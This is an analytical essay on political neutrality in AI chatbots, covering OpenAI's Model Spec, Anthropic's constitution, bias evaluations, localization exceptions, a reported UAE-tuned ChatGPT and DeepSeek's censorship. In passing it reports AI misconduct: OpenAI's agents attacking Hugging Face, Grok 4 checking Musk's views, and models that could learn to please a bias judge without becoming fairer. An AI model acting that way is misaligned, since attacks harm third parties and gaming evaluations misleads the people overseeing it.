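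A related user-level rule covers requests to argue one side of an issue. OpenAI's examples include arguing that buildings should be limited to three storeys and that Stalin was a good leader, though the Stalin argument should mention the millions of deaths his regime caused. When a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should try. This departs from the 2024 default against changing anyone's mind.

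Most of the political examples come from American arguments. In one, a user asks whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day, and the model should answer "Absolutely!" and mention freedom and sacrifice. OpenAI rejects an answer that brings up marginalised communities and the work that remains, because it implies that there is a correct way to celebrate. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticised the February version on this kind of point, calling it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. Readers will disagree about whether the rejected Independence Day answer offers useful history or lectures them.

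#### The October 2026 version

According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, lists no further revision up to 24 November.

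OpenAI deleted most of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that style should vary with each user's language, culture and preferences. It kept objectivity as one of the firmer rules. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users and business customers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In one example, a committed Democrat asks about the Supreme Court, and OpenAI marks as bad an answer that opens by blaming the court's "conservative majority" for making agencies' work harder.

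thezvi agrees with that example but complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers, so they fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. His complaint applies with particular force to national politics. Nobody needs much guidance to see that a user's party membership is not a request for slanted news. It is much less clear what objectivity requires when a user's whole country teaches one account of a war and its neighbour teaches another.

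### Where the rules take a side

OpenAI illustrates "No topic is off limits" with the question "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" The approved answer describes the pro-democracy demonstrations of 1989 and the massacre, and adds that China still heavily censors discussion of them. One example of an unacceptable answer is a refusal in the same words that DeepSeek's app used in February 2025. The other describes the square's monuments, its national celebrations and Mao's founding of the People's Republic there in 1949, but leaves out the protests.

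The approved answer would almost certainly break the Chinese rules against harming the national image and inciting subversion. The answer about monuments would be much safer for a provider in Beijing, but it is arguably the worse of the two bad answers, because a student who read it might never learn that anything was missing. A company that served the Chinese public could not truthfully publish this page of the Model Spec as a description of all its products without adding an exception.

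An instruction to avoid the massacre would meet resistance from several other rules, even though "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline:

- The user-level rule "Do not lie" covers withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. An explicit instruction from a business customer can override it.
- A root rule on confidential instructions tells the model not to apply them quietly in a way that would mislead the user, unless someone has explicitly marked them as confidential. In OpenAI's harmless example, a customer allows only metric units, so the model tells a user who asked for miles that it cannot use them.
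- OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself.

A ministry's service built on OpenAI's model could therefore avoid discussing the massacre under the published rules, but the model should normally say that there is something it cannot discuss. A government that wanted to keep citizens from noticing the omission would object to that disclosure.

OpenAI drops neutrality for fundamental human rights violations. If asked "Is genocide justified?" or "Should slavery be legal?", the model should clearly state that these are wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality wherever there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The text does not define a fundamental human rights violation, so readers have to infer from the examples that the category includes genocide and slavery but not euthanasia. The death penalty could be classified either way, since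 many European governments regard abolishing it as a matter of human rights, while China, India and the United States still have it.

The exception also settles fewer international disputes than it seems to, because governments rarely defend genocide but often deny that a particular event was one. Turkey rejects the term for the killing of Armenians during the First World War, and China rejects it for its treatment of the Uyghurs, although the US government has used it in both cases. Even if a model condemns genocide, the ordinary rule about evidence and significant views still governs whether it applies the word to a particular event.

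### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides of a political divide. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded words, and generally not share its opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a view it does not hold, in terms that people who do hold it would recognise. Business customers can change these defaults, for example to get one-sided material for debate practice.

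The constitution limits this reticence to questions, such as the ethics of abortion, on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people find the answer unwelcome.

The published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 made this more specific. If a user asks for an argument in favour of a political position, Claude should write the best case that the position's defenders would make and present it as their case. It should refuse only for very extreme positions, such as those advocating targeted political violence. It should end by mentioning opposing views or factual disputes, even if it agrees with the position. Claude may decline to give its own opinion on a current controversy, as many people would at work, but it does not have to deny having one.

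These rules would often produce the same answer as OpenAI's, though not always. OpenAI's sample argument for three-storey buildings presents only that side, whereas Claude would add a note about the opposing view. When asked about affirmative action, OpenAI's model may reply that it has no opinions, while Claude could decline to share one.

thezvi describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue. That difference would affect a negotiation with a government. An official who dislikes the Tiananmen answer can point to the clause that requires it and ask OpenAI for an exception. With Anthropic, the same official would have to argue about what a fair-minded civil servant would tell a student, and might come away without knowing whether anything had changed.

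### Neutrality, objectivity, balance and even-handedness

Companies and governments use "neutrality", "objectivity", "balance" and "even-handedness" almost interchangeably, but a developer has to train and test for something more exact. Neutrality means favouring no side. Objectivity means following the evidence, whichever side it helps. Balance means giving competing views fair space within a single answer. Even-handedness means treating opposing positions equally well, which can only be judged across several answers.

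Suppose a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits challenging the result, and recounts in disputed states confirmed it, but many Republican voters still believe the election was stolen.

| Standard | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Report that people disagree about the result, and endorse neither view |
| Objectivity | Answer no, and explain what the courts and recounts found |
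| Balance | Set out the claims of fraud and the evidence against them at similar length |
| Even-handedness | Apply the same standard of proof that it applies to claims by some Democrats about Ohio in 2004 |

The neutral answer misleads by suggesting that the evidence is evenly divided. The balanced answer could do the same, unless the model gives each side space according to the evidence for it, as OpenAI's rule partly requires. Even-handedness doesn't determine the answer, because a model could satisfy it by either endorsing or rejecting both parties' claims of fraud.

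The American order on federal purchases combines two of these standards by requiring models to be both truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The two are fairly compatible on a tax question but conflict on the 2020 election, where a vendor has to guess which one a federal official would put first. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose objectivity when the facts are clear and something closer to balance when the dispute is about values. This division is sensible, but it shifts the political argument to which facts are clear.

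#### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no developer can remove political bias completely. People disagree about what counts as neutral, so a model that satisfies one group will look slanted to another. Bias also enters through the training text, the developer's training choices, and the way users phrase their questions. Even choosing which views to mention favours those views. Fisher and colleagues add that complete neutrality would not always be desirable, for example on genocide or slavery.

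The paper does not conclude that developers should give up. It borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways to approximate it at three levels:

- **In an answer**, a model can refuse, avoid the contested part, present several reasonable views, or take a side and disclose that it has done so.
- **Across a system**, a developer can give all users the same treatment, let the model reflect each user's own views, or publish how the system works.
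- **Across the market**, different companies can offer models with different leanings, so that no single view dominates.

Some of these methods are incompatible. A model cannot treat a Democrat and a Republican identically and also reflect each one's opinions. In its October 2026 example, OpenAI chooses identical treatment unless the user explicitly asks for something else. It also rejects refusal as a general solution because it regards refusal as an agenda in itself.

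A diverse market of models is the approximation that fits national demands most easily, but it is also the easiest for a government to abuse. If French, Indian and American users could each choose among several models, a slant in one of them would matter less. But if each government arranged for a single approved model, users within a country would all get the same slant, even though models would vary across the world.

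A defender of the American rule could reply that it can be applied even if perfect neutrality is impossible, just as lawyers can identify a judge who favours one party even though no judge is perfectly impartial. This reply is convincing for gross bias, such as an instruction to praise a particular president. It is weaker for small differences of emphasis, where Fisher and colleagues' point about competing standards is strongest and where an official would have the most freedom to decide that an unwelcome answer is biased.

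### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

OpenAI published its political-bias evaluation in October 2025. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the company wrote roughly 500 test questions based on US party platforms and "culturally salient issues". Each topic had five versions, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged conservative to neutral to emotionally charged liberal. A good model should stay objective in all five, though its answers may differ.

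Another OpenAI model then graded the answers for five faults:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- amplifying the user's political emotion;
- covering only one side of a question that has several;
- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also found that charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. It separately estimated, based on real use, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

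The 0.01% figure makes political bias look rarer than it is, because most people ask ChatGPT about homework, recipes and code, where answers could hardly be politically biased. If only one response in a hundred concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. The 30% figure is more informative because it comes from political questions, but it is a relative change on OpenAI's own scale, so readers cannot tell from it how biased a typical answer remains.

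The press article on the evaluation objects that OpenAI never defines bias, and that the test has little to do with finding the truth and mainly measures whether ChatGPT behaves like an opinionated conversation partner. That description fits most of the five faults. A calm answer that covers both sides could score well even if it got the unemployment rate wrong. The test still measures something useful, because a chatbot that agreed with every angry user would reinforce what each one already thinks.

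Anthropic (2025) published a different test a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair requests the same task from opposite political positions. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay on why the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better, and the other for the same essay about the Republicans' approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read both answers together and graded whether the model had helped both sides equally well, whether it had acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether it had refused.

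| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four scores for even-handedness are too close to rank with any confidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not match every model's settings exactly. The other measures varied more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly the same for even-handedness, but Opus acknowledged opposing arguments in 46% of its answers and Sonnet in 28%.

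A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still show a preference when someone asks for its opinion. Grok 4 scored high on paired tasks only a few months after it had searched for Elon Musk's views before answering questions about Israel.

#### The problem of self-grading

Each company wrote its own questions, chose its own standard and used its own model as the judge. A model trained to treat certain phrasing as neutral will probably give high scores to answers that use it. If the company later trains its models to improve the score, they may learn to produce answers the judge scores highly without becoming fairer.

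Anthropic tried to check this by having other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while two human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other in only 85%. The result makes simple favouritism towards Claude less likely, but the models could still share a bias, since they learned from much of the same text. The human disagreement suggests that people who read the same pair of answers often disagree about whether a model treated both sides equally.

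For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans, rather than AI judges, to rate answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left on most of the questions. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant in the answers.

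This study measures perception, which politicians and customers will react to but which is a poor guide to accuracy. If the evidence on a question favours one party's position, an accurate answer will look slanted to the other party's supporters. The study also predates the GPT-5 models, so its finding about OpenAI does not contradict the company's later claim of improvement.

All three tests use American politics. Osmonbekov's 2026 case study found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, a difference that neither developer's score would show. An Indian ministry that wanted to know whether Claude treats the Congress party and the Bharatiya Janata Party equally would have to write its own pairs in several languages and find graders both parties would accept.

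### Did governments cause the rewrites?

The timing has led some observers to suspect political pressure. *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints* raised that possibility about the February 2025 version of OpenAI's specification, published three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave | Government action nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Published the first Model Spec, with objectivity as a default | To get feedback on how models should behave | India's advisory on AI bias, March 2024 |
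| January 2025 | Removed "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper | To "streamline" the paper | Trump took office on 20 January |
| February 2025 | Rewrote the political rules around "intellectual freedom" | Feedback and research | An order of 23 January called for AI free from "ideological bias" |
| September 2025 | Clarified parts of the truth-seeking chapter | Public input | The order on federal purchases, 23 July |
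| October 2025 | Published its bias test and, separately, revised the Model Spec | Users' trust; users' well-being | Federal guidance on neutrality was due in November |
| October 2026 | Reorganised the Model Spec around five values | More capable models | The GSA contract clause took effect on 19 October |

The American order cannot have created the basic rule of objectivity, because OpenAI had adopted it as a default more than a year earlier and Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. The order could at most have encouraged the companies to keep these rules, emphasise them or publish evidence that they worked.

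OpenAI wrote in its "economic blueprint", a set of policy proposals for the United States, that AI models should be politically unbiased by default. It deleted the phrase a few days later, in January 2025. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reports the company's explanation that it was streamlining the document and that the Model Spec already covered objectivity. The deletion is odd evidence of political pressure, because a company trying to please the incoming administration would more naturally have kept the phrase. But OpenAI might equally have deleted it to avoid a standard that politicians could hold against it.

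Political pressure is a more plausible explanation for the February changes. Trump's order of 23 January imposed no duty on chatbots, but it set a policy direction, and a company could easily anticipate what might follow. OpenAI denied that it had made the changes to please the administration and told TechCrunch that they reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control. The document had also been in preparation for some time. OpenAI said that it drew on feedback about the first version, and that some of the changes were informed by pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company conceded that those studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

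Chatbots in 2023 and 2024 often refused harmless requests or added moral lectures, which annoyed users of every political persuasion. Conservatives also complained that the models favoured the left. Two of the most prominent critics, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, then took positions in or close to the White House. From January 2025, the same complaint could come from a customer, a competitor and an official at once, so an outsider can hardly separate commercial pressure from state pressure.

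The Model Spec and the White House order on federal purchases use the same example, but this doesn't show that one influenced the other. In the Model Spec, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and OpenAI requires the answer "Yes". The order lists a model's opposite answer as an example of biased AI. The question had already become a popular way to mock chatbots in February 2024, when Google's Gemini gave the answer that the order later cited, so OpenAI and the White House could both have taken it from the same online argument.

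Other explanations fit the later revisions at least as well. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted changes where they did not. The September revision followed two weeks later, and OpenAI credits the survey for some of the changes to the truth-seeking chapter. The revision of 27 October 2025 dealt mainly with mental health and users' emotional reliance on chatbots. A year later, CNA connected the five-value version with the scrutiny that followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The political rules changed little in that version, although the new federal contract clause had taken effect ten days earlier.

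The bias tests are more likely to have been a response to the government. OpenAI published its test less than three months after the order, while federal officials were still deciding what evidence of neutrality to request from vendors. Anthropic released its own in November, three weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly answered White House criticism that included charges of political bias. Both companies sell to federal agencies and stood to benefit from a good score.

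Even here, Anthropic may have influenced the government rather than the reverse. The federal guidance of December 2025 suggests using paired political prompts to test for bias, and Anthropic had published such a test four weeks earlier. This doesn't prove that officials copied Anthropic, because researchers had used matched prompts for years. So a similarity between a company's test and a government's request is only weak evidence that the request came first.

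OpenAI's account of how it revises the Model Spec does not settle whether governments influence the changes. OpenAI lists public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in its safety policies, and new products as the usual causes. Governments are not on that list, but the company's legal and global affairs staff comment on drafts, and one of the document's stated goals is to protect OpenAI's licence to operate. An official's complaint could influence the text through these staff without anyone recording it as a government request.

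Dated drafts or messages between officials and the companies could settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published any. The new disclosure rules are unlikely to change that, because both the GSA clause and M-26-04 deal with changes made for other governments. Neither would require a developer to disclose a White House request to change its rules on political topics.

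## Country-specific versions and legal exceptions

A company's published rules on politics are general, but the laws that conflict with them usually apply in only one country. For example, a country might make it a crime to damage the reputation of its late founder. If a student there asks a chatbot whether the founder took bribes, the company's specification calls for a factual answer, which could break that law.

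The company could apply one rule to all users, so that the student reads the same thing as a student abroad. It would then have to either break the country's law by applying its own rule or hide the allegations from users everywhere by applying the country's rule.

Instead of building a separate version for each country, a developer could run one model with disclosed legal exceptions. A student who asked about a country's founder would get the usual account without the bribery allegations, and a notice that the law requires the omission. A national version can depart further from the usual account, because post-training for one country or its government could lead the model to praise the founder's honesty without any notice.

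Outsiders can check a legal exception more easily than a country-specific version. They can compare the omitted passage with the statute, whereas a country-specific version may also change emphasis and vocabulary on subjects that no law mentions.

### OpenAI's red lines and their exception

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with "red-line principles". These are the company's promises about how it will use and adapt its models, separate from the ranked instructions that the model follows.

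Some of OpenAI's commitments apply to every deployment. It says it will never let its models facilitate severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion", manipulation, and uses that erode participation in civic processes, and says it will protect privacy.

The other promises cover only first-party consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Under these promises, people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and be able to see the important rules behind the model's behaviour. Localization, "except as it relates to legal compliance", should also never override any principle above the guideline level.

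Objectivity is a user-level principle, one level above a guideline, so the localization promise protects it. The exception removes that protection for any change that "relates to" legal compliance, which is a looser test than whether a law requires the change. A statute that bans a statement clearly qualifies, and a licence condition probably does. A phone call from a ministry should not qualify, although a cautious lawyer could argue that ignoring the ministry would put the licence at risk.

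The promise also leaves room for country-specific changes that no law requires. "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so the red lines do not prevent OpenAI from making ChatGPT more reluctant to discuss a subject in one country because people there find it offensive. Other rules, such as the one against withholding important facts, would still limit how far OpenAI could go.

#### The February 2026 policy

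On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published a localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. According to OpenAI, governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us", not just translated systems. The policy keeps the distinction between all deployments and first-party ones, but some of its promises differ from those in the Model Spec.

| Question about ChatGPT | Model Spec, October 2025 | Localization policy, February 2026 |
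|---|---|---|
| Can localization override objectivity? | No, except for legal compliance | No. It may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts |
| What will OpenAI tell users about omissions? | It promises "further transparency" about significant changes, including those due to local laws | Each response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it |
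| What about added material? | No separate promise | ChatGPT will identify it |

Two of the February promises are hard to keep at the same time. If a law forces OpenAI to remove the bribery allegations from an answer about the founder, the substance of the answer changes, even if ChatGPT clearly states that something was left out.

The most sensible way to reconcile the policy with the Model Spec is to read "localization" as voluntary adaptation. OpenAI could then adjust tone, but never facts, to suit local taste. It could remove facts only when a law required it, and with a notice. But OpenAI does not state this reading, and both texts treat legal compliance as part of localization. The Model Spec makes it an exception to a rule about localization, and the policy lists "respecting local laws" among the things that make AI locally relevant.

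Even on the generous reading, the Model Spec and the policy conflict over statements required by law. A law might order chatbots to describe a disputed island as national territory. The Model Spec's exception is broad enough to allow this. The policy requires ChatGPT to identify added information, but nowhere allows a law to add a claim that changes the balance of facts. OpenAI could label the statement as legally required, which would at least stop users from mistaking it for the model's ordinary answer.

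In March 2026, OpenAI restated its promise not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The promise has no legal exception, but it covers only system messages and does not mention retraining or output filters.

#### The newest Model Spec

The version of 29 October 2026 probably leaves the exception in place. thezvi compared it with an earlier version he does not identify and found the red-line principles unchanged. OpenAI lists no change to localization in its notes on the August and October revisions, as copied by Releasebot.

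If the red lines still have their 2025 wording, OpenAI has not added the stricter February promises to them. The promise to mark every omission would then appear only in a policy post, and the company could abandon it without revising its specification.

### A government version for the UAE

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was building a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The project, which could test that policy, is a partnership with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

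OpenAI officials told Semafor that this version was for the government's own use. The claims about its politics come from unnamed people. One of them, who had worked on the project, told Semafor that the Emiratis also hoped the chatbot's political answers would match the monarchy's position. This is reasonable evidence of what a participant thought the client wanted, but not that OpenAI agreed to it. The parties were still working out the details.

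OpenAI planned to tune the version through post-training because training a new model from scratch would cost too much. Everyone else in the country would keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI would alter it only where Emirati law prohibits content, and would notify users when it did. The UAE would therefore have two of the three arrangements, with a national version for officials and disclosed legal exceptions for the public.

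#### Would the monarchy's line break the policy?

If a user asks why the UAE has no elected parliament with the power to pass laws, an objective answer would explain that the Federal National Council is advisory and that the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members. It would then give arguments for this system, such as stability, and against it, including the treatment of people who have petitioned for change. An answer that followed the monarchy's position might praise consultation as the national tradition and leave out how petitioners have been treated.

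In the consumer version of ChatGPT, that second answer would clearly break the February policy, because it changes the balance of facts. The legal exception in the Model Spec would not justify all of it. The UAE punishes online material that damages the reputation of the state or its rulers, so OpenAI might have a legal reason to leave out some criticism, but a ban on criticism does not require a chatbot to add praise.

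OpenAI encourages business customers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises, but does not require them to. Ministries using the government's version would probably belong to one of these groups, so a ministry could have the model defend the council without marking anything as missing or added.

OpenAI justifies this gap by saying that the consumer promises may not make sense for every organisation and that users can always turn to ChatGPT itself for "a transparent experience". This is a fair reply for an official using the tuned model at work, provided the global version stays available in the country. It is much less convincing if the ministry puts the tuned model on a public website, because a citizen who asked there about the right to petition would have no reason to suspect that another version would answer differently.

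The promises that cover all deployments would still apply, as would OpenAI's usage policies. A model could help an official draft a speech in praise of the council without breaking any of the red lines, but identifying critics for the police would break the ones on persecution and surveillance. A public chatbot that gives thousands of people the same one-sided account of their political system is a less clear case. It could count as manipulation at scale or as eroding civic participation, but the principles do not define the difference between persuasion and manipulation.

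A defender of the arrangement could argue that governments, like companies, may control the output of their own tools. OpenAI lets any business customer set a viewpoint, so a ministry that asks to do the same is not asking for a privilege. This argument is good when the ministry writes its own system prompt. It is weaker when OpenAI does the post-training, because the company is then producing the slant rather than just allowing it.

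The tuning might also fail. Albergotti points out that language models are somewhat unpredictable, that users can find ways around restrictions, and that people in countries with strict censorship may prefer open models they can run themselves. He expects governments to find chatbots harder to control than social media.

### What Abu Dhabi had received by November 2026

Nine months later, the tuned version had still not appeared in the public announcements. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements, which Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) describes:

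- The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's technology across its operations, with the help of Inception42, a subsidiary of G42.
- The Abu Dhabi government will convert selected regulations into a format that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates.
- The state investor Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments.
- OpenAI and Inception42 will spend five years expanding the use of AI in the UAE's government, businesses and education.

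None of these descriptions mentions political answers, speech restrictions or a version of ChatGPT with an Emirati outlook. The five-year agreement is the most likely to contain such terms, because it is the broadest and covers both government and schools. Its published summary is too general to show whether it does, and Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) notes that the official statement did not even give the value of the contracts.

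The regulations project involves content only in a narrow sense. The system applies the government's rules, links each assessment to the relevant regulation, and leaves the final decision to an official. Checking whether a shipment of cheese has the right certificate doesn't require political neutrality. The same design would become political if Abu Dhabi used it to check newspaper articles against its media laws, but there is no sign of this. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* stresses that only one pilot exists so far, on food imports.

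OpenAI now offers "UAE inference residency", which, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, means that the computers generating the answers are in the UAE. This is not evidence of a national version, because the same weights, given the same text, behave the same way wherever they run.

ADNOC has also given ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026). Nothing suggests that ADNOC has changed the model's political answers, but these accounts are part of an organisation's subscription, which the consumer promises do not cover.

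OpenAI's own account of the partnership does not mention political tuning. In WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), Rod Solaimani, who leads the company's policy work in the region, discusses chips, energy, worker training and the four agreements. The omission is weak evidence that no tuning took place, because WAM is the UAE's state news agency and OpenAI could have delivered a tuned version to the government without announcing it.

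The UAE has ways to press OpenAI without passing a law. It is a customer and hosts a large data-centre project in which OpenAI is a partner. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, already owns shares in OpenAI, and Infobae reports that OpenAI was seeking billions more from Emirati state investors when it signed the November agreements. None of this proves that OpenAI has made concessions on content. If it changed the consumer version of ChatGPT to please an investor, the exception for legal compliance would not apply, because a shareholder's wish is not a legal requirement.

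### Estonia's schools

The other known national project, a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia, looks much more harmless. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it was piloting this version, "incorporating local curricula and pedagogical approaches". The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for schools and universities.

Most of the changes needed to adapt a chatbot to a country's schools would be uncontroversial. A chatbot given information about when Estonian pupils learn quadratic equations can explain them at the right level. It can also ask pupils to attempt a problem before showing them the solution, if teachers want that. Changes like these affect how and in what order the chatbot explains something, but not the facts.

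History is harder to separate from politics. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied and annexed the country in 1940, while the Russian government maintains that Estonia joined lawfully. The Estonian curriculum matches the evidence, so the chatbot can follow both the curriculum and OpenAI's objectivity rule. Another country's curriculum might leave out a well-documented massacre, and OpenAI has not said which the chatbot would follow in that case.

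The Estonian pupil is not clearly better protected than the Emirati official. ChatGPT Edu is also a subscription for organisations, so OpenAI encourages Edu administrators to follow its promises to consumers but does not require them to. The suggestion that users can always consult the ordinary ChatGPT is less convincing when the user is a teenager who does all her schoolwork through the school's account.

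The two projects differ in their reported purpose. Estonia's project is for teaching, whereas one person says that the UAE's client hoped for a political line. OpenAI's rules depend mainly on the type of product, so they treat the two alike. To distinguish them, the company would have to consider how a change affects the answers, and extend its rule on the substance and balance of facts to at least those organisations that serve the public or teach children.

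### A question about gay rights

Albergotti illustrates OpenAI's plan for the global ChatGPT with a hypothetical law against promoting LGBTQ+ content. Similar laws exist in Russia, which extended its ban to audiences of all ages in 2022, and in Hungary, which passed a ban covering minors in 2021. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the example here is an invented country with a similar ban, where an adult asks the consumer version why some countries allow same-sex marriage.

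The usual answer would include the fact that the Netherlands was the first country to allow same-sex marriage, in 2001. It would then give supporters' arguments about equality and the legal security of families, followed by opponents' arguments about religion and tradition.

Whether this answer is illegal depends on what "promotion" means. If it means urging people to adopt a view, ChatGPT can give a balanced explanation in full. If it includes any favourable mention, ChatGPT has to leave out the supporters' arguments. A company's lawyers will tend to choose the broader meaning, because the state may fine the company for saying too much but rarely for saying too little. Much of the censorship under a vague law can therefore come from the company's own caution.

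Under the wider meaning, OpenAI could respond in three ways.

| Response | What the user reads | What the user can tell | Under the February policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent omission | The dates and the opponents' arguments | Nothing appears to be missing | Breaks the promise to mark omissions |
| Marked omission | The same text, with a note that arguments for same-sex marriage are missing because local law bans promoting it | What kind of material is missing, and why | Keeps the promise to mark omissions, but the balance has still changed |
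| Rewritten answer | Governments gave in to activists, and marriage is naturally between a man and a woman | Nothing appears to be wrong | Breaks the promises on facts and on marking additions |

Silently omitting the arguments for same-sex marriage is worse than refusing to answer, because the user comes away believing that there is hardly any case for it. A user who is refused an answer knows to look elsewhere.

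The law does not excuse the rewritten answer, because a ban on promotion does not require anyone to argue against gay rights. ChatGPT could lawfully report that the government considers marriage to be between a man and a woman, a fact about the government that an objective answer might include anyway. The answer becomes deceptive when the model presents the government's opinion as its own conclusion.

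Marking the omission is clearly the best of the three options, but it leaves the answer unbalanced, because the opponents' reasons appear in full and the supporters' are replaced by a note. OpenAI could restore the balance by removing both sides' arguments, but that would also delete material that the law allows. A better compromise, if the lawyers accept it, is to keep one neutral sentence stating that supporters base their case on equality, and to mark only the missing detail.

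Albergotti imagines a blunter notice, in which ChatGPT would tell users that their request violates the law in their country. This would block the whole answer, including the dates and the opponents' arguments. The notice would also probably be wrong, since asking why a law exists elsewhere doesn't promote anything, and it could frighten someone who has reason to fear the police. The February policy is more precise: the user still gets an answer, and the notice concerns the missing information.

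#### Who writes the notice?

Omissions are easiest to mark when a separate filter makes them, because the filter has a record of each deletion and can attach a notice every time. If post-training has taught the model never to produce the supporters' arguments, there is no deletion to record. OpenAI would have to train the model to write the notice as well, and the model would sometimes leave it out. The promise to mark omissions "in each model response" is therefore much harder to keep in a national version than in a global model with a filter.

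Some governments will also dislike the notice because it shows readers that a banned argument exists, which an official might regard as promotion. The February policy has no provision for a law that forbids the notice. In that case, OpenAI could break the law, break its promise, or decline to answer the question.

A gay man in the same country might also ask for safety information, such as how to protect himself from HIV or where to get help after an attack. The Model Spec makes a legal exception to its promise about localization, but not to its promise of easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. On a close reading, this commits OpenAI to answering him even if an official calls the answer promotion, but the company has not published an example that would confirm this.

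### When one country's rule reaches everyone

A company that finds it too complicated to vary answers by country can apply one country's restriction worldwide. It may also do so by accident if it trains the restriction into weights that everybody uses.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case of a chatbot giving one government's position to users in other countries. Tests by Naseh and colleagues showed that people who downloaded the weights got Beijing's account of Taiwan wherever they lived, often in Korean or Farsi as well as Chinese. China's rules did not require DeepSeek to give that answer to users outside China, and no one has proved that the rules caused DeepSeek to train R1 to give it.

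Much of the harm from R1's censorship fell on people outside DeepSeek. Students and journalists outside China who asked for information got the Chinese government's position instead. Companies that wanted to use R1 without the censorship had to pay for more training, as Perplexity did. The censorship also hurt DeepSeek by giving its foreign rivals and the US government an easy criticism.

The cause is much clearer in an older case from outside AI. In the weeks before the June 2020 anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, the Chinese government told the video-call company Zoom that several online commemorations were illegal in China and demanded that it end them. Zoom could not yet block only the participants in mainland China, so it ended three meetings. It also shut the hosts' accounts, although two hosts were in the United States and one was in Hong Kong, where local law allowed the meetings.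 After an outcry, Zoom restored the accounts and promised that Chinese government requests would no longer affect anyone outside the mainland. It also said it would build a tool to block participants by location.

Zoom thus replaced worldwide censorship with more precise local censorship. Campaigners in America could hold their meetings again, but people in mainland China could expect Zoom to block them more efficiently. A developer makes the same trade when it replaces a worldwide restriction with a legal exception.

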